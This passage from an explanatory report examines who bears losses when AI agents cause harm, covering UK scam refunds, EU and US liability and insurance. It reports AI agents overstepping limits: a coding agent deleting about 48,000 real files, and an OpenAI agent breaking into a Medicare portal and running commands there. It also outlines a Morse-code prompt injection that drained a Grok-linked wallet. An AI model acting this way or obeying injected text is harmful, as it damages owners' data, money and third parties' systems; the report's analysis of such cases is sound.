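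Keeping backups out of an agent's reach matters because telling it to work on a copy may not be enough. Cross also describes a case from September 2026 in which a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a test copy of a project. A Windows folder link confused the agent about where the copy ended, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes another coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April. People are unlikely to notice and intervene that quickly, so the backup has to exist already.

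### Agents that lost their own cryptocurrency

Cases involving agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets test more directly what a public record achieves. In three such cases, anyone could see the payment and the receiving address on a public ledger, but the outcomes were quite different.

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On March 18, 2025, it sent 55.5 ether, worth about $104,000, to a stranger. The ledger didn't show why. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's account posted that it "got baited" into paying, but its maintainer said that a hacker had got into a control panel and queued two malicious replies. The agent's account also seems to have put the loss at only 30 ether.

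The maintainer's team moved the agent's keys and reported the hacker's wallet. But the hacker had deleted their X account, which made them harder to identify (Poddar, 2025, *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack*). Nobody appears to have announced that the ether was recovered.

Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its memecoins in February 2026, did so by mistake. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its owner, writing as pashpashpash, says the agent meant to send a stranger about $300 worth. It bought that amount, then checked its balance and sent everything in the wallet. It had forgotten that it already owned 52 million tokens, a gift from the token's creator.

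A software crash had erased the agent's recent memory but left its wallet unchanged. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws the same distinction between what an agent knows and what it has changed in the world. Resetting an agent's memory doesn't undo its actions and may lead to new mistakes.

The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for about $40,000, or roughly 9% of their quoted value, according to SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings*. The tokens' value later rose to nearly $550,000. Even if the recipient had handed over all the proceeds, the owner would have recovered only a small fraction of the tokens' value at either price. A wallet-enforced limit of $500 per transfer would have blocked this transfer while still allowing the smaller gift the agent intended.

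The third case ended in a partial recovery. In May 2026, an attacker targeted a wallet that the crypto service Bankr had created for Grok, xAI's chatbot. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The message tricked Grok and Bankr's agent into sending 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

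The attacker quickly sold the tokens and deleted their X profile, much as in the AIXBT case, but Bankr says about 80% of the money came back. TodayOnChain reports that the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the money probably came back more because people had identified the attacker than because the payment was publicly recorded, although the record may have helped them identify the attacker. Bankr has since stopped its agent from acting on replies on X.

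## Who pays when nothing is recovered

Victims often get their money back even though nobody has caught the thief or found the stolen assets. Someone else pays, either because a rule or contract requires it or because they would lose their customers if they refused. Binance's customers, for example, got their assets back while the hackers still had most of what they had stolen.

### Five routes to compensation

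| Route | Who pays | What the payer needs from a record | Common reason it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own funds | The company that lost the assets | What each customer had before the loss | The company can't afford it |
| Insurance | An insurer | What happened, what it cost, and whether the policyholder met the policy's conditions | The policy excludes the loss |
| Industry relief fund | Other companies | How much each victim lost | Nobody has to contribute |
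| Mandatory reimbursement | Banks and other payment firms | That the payment took place and that someone deceived the victim | The rule doesn't cover that kind of payment |
| Liability | A company that a court finds responsible | What caused the harm, and who has to answer for it | The victim can't prove the case, or the law excludes the loss |

None of these routes depends on tracing the stolen assets. The payer may still trace them afterwards to reduce its loss. In *AA v Persons Unknown*, the insurer paid the ransom and then traced the bitcoin.

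A record is often more useful for working out how much each victim should get, and public ledgers are very good for this. After the Kelp theft, anyone could check how much rsETH each address held, which made it easier for the DeFi United fund to calculate what was missing.

When a company, insurer or bank reimburses the victim, the cost falls on the company's shareholders, the insurer's other policyholders or the bank's other customers. This can still be better than leaving the loss with the victim if those people can bear it more easily, or if the payer is well placed to prevent the next theft.

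### The UK's reimbursement rule

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as their builder or bank. UK banks already had to refund most payments that a customer hadn't authorised, but that rule didn't cover these transfers because the victims had authorised them. Some banks refunded victims voluntarily. Payment Expert (2026) reports that Nationwide and TSB repaid more than 80% of such losses, while Monzo and Danske Bank were among those that repaid the least.

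Since October 7, 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse these victims, up to £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable. The victim's bank pays the victim, and the bank that received the money covers half, according to FF News. To decide a claim, the victim's bank needs to know about the payment and the deception, but not who the fraudster is or where the money went next.

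The Payment Systems Regulator oversees the scheme. Its July update, PSR (2026), shows that victims had got back £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in covered claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

If £316 million was 88% of the losses, the total was about £359 million, and victims were not reimbursed for about £43 million. The £100 deduction could explain most of that, since deducting £100 from each of the 301,500 covered claims would total about £30 million.

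The 88% leaves out claims that banks rejected, and about 137,000 of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule. The rate for all claims rose from 54% to 65% under the rule, according to a review by the consultants Frontier Economics that the PSR published in 2026. That is still about ten times the 6.5% that Global Ledger calculated for cryptocurrency hacks in 2025, although the typical bank fraud is much smaller than the typical hack, and most hacks involve no bank that could be made to cover the loss.

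Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* lists the main exceptions. The scheme doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency. A bank can also refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud or was particularly careless. So someone tricked into making a domestic bank transfer will probably get their money back even though the public can't see the transfer, while the scheme doesn't cover a bitcoin payment that everyone can see.

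#### Carelessness and cost

Some critics predicted that customers would become reckless once they knew banks would repay them. Frontier found no evidence of this, and banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. The low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers stayed as careful as before, because they could become a little less careful and still get their refund. FF News reports that repaid victims said they felt more vigilant, but people aren't very good judges of their own vigilance.

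The fall in fraud is better evidence. Frontier estimates that the rule reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Customers may have become somewhat more careless, but any losses this caused seem smaller than those prevented by banks' better checks.

A refund rule can prevent fraud as well as repay victims. A bank that let a fraudster open an account used to lose little when stolen money passed through it. Now it pays half of each refund, so it has a reason to check new accounts more carefully. Banks' main complaint is the cost. In February 2026, Silvija Krupena of the payments consultancy RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that the UK had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". Frontier estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, after subtracting the extra costs to payment firms.

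UK Finance, which represents the banks, replies that Frontier undercounts slow frauds. Frontier dates each scam by when the victim paid, so its recent figures leave out romance and investment scams that victims haven't noticed yet. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise. This is a fair objection to Frontier's estimate that fraud fell, but it doesn't affect the finding that more victims now get their money back.

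The regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks objected. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) says a formal consultation on making outcomes more consistent was due in December 2026.

It isn't clear whether the rule would help someone whose AI agent paid a fraudster. The rule covers consumers who are deceived into sending a payment. If hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into paying while its owner was asleep, the bank could argue that nobody deceived the consumer.

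### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

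Liability is strict, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The victim does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Because this can be very hard with complex software, the directive helps in several steps:

1. The victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets.
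3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

An agent's log is an obvious thing to request at the second step. A manufacturer that kept no log has none to disclose, but it also has less evidence to disprove a presumption. A court can also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging features. That example will matter more once the AI Act's postponed logging duties take effect.

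The directive also makes it less important to find the step that went wrong. A victim can sue the company that sold the whole agent without knowing whether the main agent or a sub-agent made the mistake. If the agent was defective, the company owes the victim no less even if a stranger planted the instructions that fooled the agent.

But a victim would first have to show that an agent is defective if planted text can fool it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer could argue that every model can be fooled sometimes. The victim could reply that software sold for paying bills should at least check an account number it has just found on the web. The victim's argument seems stronger the cheaper and more common such checks are.

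#### What the directive leaves out

Only people can claim, not companies, and the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for work doesn't count, and neither does data used for work. Applied to agents' mistakes like those described earlier, the directive would work roughly like this:

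| What a defective agent did | Could the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photos that had no backup | Yes |
| Injured someone by overheating a machine | Yes |
| Deleted a company's database | No |
| Deleted a professor's lecture notes | Probably not, because they were for work |
| Paid $5,000 to a stranger | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sent its owner's cryptocurrency to a stranger | Probably not, for the same reason |
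| Published someone's medical records | Only if this caused a recognised psychological injury |

The directive therefore offers little to people whose agents lose their money, even if the log is complete. They would have to rely on a contract or national law.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of them. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

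### The position in the United States

American victims mostly have to rely on laws that predate AI agents. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Users will therefore often be bound by what their agents buy.

US federal law limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days. The limit generally doesn't apply if the customer gave someone access to the account and that person misused it. Congress wrote this exception in the 1970s with people in mind, but a bank could argue that it also covers AI agents. If the bank were right, customers who connected an agent to their account would lose the protection for whatever the agent did there.

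Product liability law in the US has much the same gap as in Europe, because courts in many states don't allow such claims for purely financial losses. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. The case offers limited guidance because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and because it concerned conversations rather than an agent's actions.

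Since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems.

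Simple evidence can be enough to win compensation. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after they had travelled, and he kept a screenshot of the answer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees. The screenshot was enough because everyone knew the chatbot was Air Canada's, and the law already made the airline responsible for information on its website.

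### How insurers treat agents' mistakes

Many businesses have insurance against fraud, but it may not cover losses caused by an agent that a fraudster has fooled. Crime policies often distinguish between a hacker breaking into a computer and an employee being tricked into sending money, and they commonly exclude the second kind of loss or pay much less for it. An agent that obeys hidden text on a web page resembles both cases, so coverage may depend on wording that insurers wrote before such agents existed.

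Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Others see a new market. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for losses when AI products don't perform as they should, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

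Insurers have good reason to worry that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake in a given year. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never get more than 140. But if all the companies use the same model, one fault might affect them all. In the extreme case, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, or $10 billion. The average is still $100 million a year, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

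Ordinary software has already caused losses like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers at about the same time. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion.

Good logs make claims easier to settle, especially if a policy covers large payments only when a manager has approved them. Over time, insurers could also use logs to learn how often each kind of mistake happens and set a price. But better logs don't make the losses less likely to happen all at once.

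### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The breach is a good test of what follows when attribution is easy, because OpenAI came forward to say the agent was its own.

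Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
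| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then made the portal's server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

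OpenAI had the records of all this, but for almost two months nobody there seems to have known what they contained. The company found the breach when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

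Services Australia may have had server records too, but its staff hadn't noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned to notify people sooner, with partial information. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where it sat unread for a day and a half.

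#### What remedy followed

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. The offer was meant to help prevent future breaches and was not compensation based on what this one had cost. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government had to investigate the breach and ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems.

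Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said an inquiry would look at whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), drawing on Guardian and Reuters reporting, says OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach.

On November 10 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its AI review. One is to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review creates no new duty by itself. Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

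The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines will work, because AI companies are so rich, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Either punishment could make AI companies more careful, but victims would get no money from either unless the law also provided for compensation.

Albanese described the effect on people's privacy as minor, so there may have been few losses to compensate. But if the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have had no contract with OpenAI to rely on and, for nearly three months, no way of knowing that they had anything to claim. A duty to report incidents quickly would help such people more than extra detail in a log they can't see.

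### Who should bear the loss

One argument for making users bear the loss is that they decide what an agent can reach and how much it can spend. Someone who gives an agent $200 risks only $200, and if others always covered the loss, users might give agents far more access than the agents need. The argument is good when the user is a business that can negotiate its contract and read the logs. It is weaker for a consumer, who can't easily test how often an agent makes mistakes, and it doesn't apply to outsiders such as Services Australia, which never chose to use OpenAI's agent.

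*The deployer.* The company that runs an agent can often prevent mistakes at the lowest cost. Suppose a deployer's 10,000 customers lose $300,000 a year through 60 misdirected payments of $5,000 each. A check on new accounts would cost $50,000 a year and stop 50 of them, saving $250,000. If customers bear the losses, each loses only $30 a year on average and has little reason to demand the check. If the deployer bears them, adding the check saves it $200,000 a year. The main objection is that many deployers are small companies that couldn't pay for a large loss and can't fix a flaw in someone else's model.

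*The model maker.* Model makers can fix such a flaw once and protect every deployer's customers. They also know the most about how their models fail, and the largest can afford to pay. But they usually can't see what each deployer has connected the model to, and if they always paid, deployers would have less reason to add their own checks. Companies that publish their models' weights can't withdraw or monitor them afterwards, so full liability might stop some from publishing. None of these objections applies to OpenAI in the Medicare case, because OpenAI both made the model and ran the agent.

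A pooled fund can pay even when nobody knows who is responsible, or when the responsible company has gone bankrupt. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a good precedent. It compensates people injured by uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, using money from all motor insurers. If one agent payment in 100,000 went wrong and cost $5,000 on average, a levy of five cents per payment would cover the losses. However, careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless the levy depended on each company's record.

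These options can be combined. The victim could claim from the deployer, the deployer could claim from the model maker if the model was at fault, and a fund could pay when neither of them could. The UK's bank rule works similarly, in that the victim is paid first and the two banks split the cost. Companies with lawyers and access to the logs would then argue over which agent or company made the decisive error, and the victim wouldn't have to wait for the answer. Users could still bear a small part of each loss, as with the £100 deduction, to give them a reason to be careful.

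The companies could also agree, before an agent acts, on who pays. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's submission to the Financial Stability Board (which monitors the global financial system), proposes a gateway between agents and their tools. It would block any high-impact action, such as a bank transfer, unless the agent presented a valid credential naming the responsible parties. Each action would leave a signed receipt for use in insurance claims and lawsuits.

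Erik P calls the idea that "logging equals accountability" a common misconception, because an ordinary log may not show who authorised an action. The proposed receipt has the same gap as Sharif's log format, because it stores an action's details only as a hash. Naming a responsible company doesn't ensure that it can pay, so the gateway would probably also need to check for insurance or a deposit.
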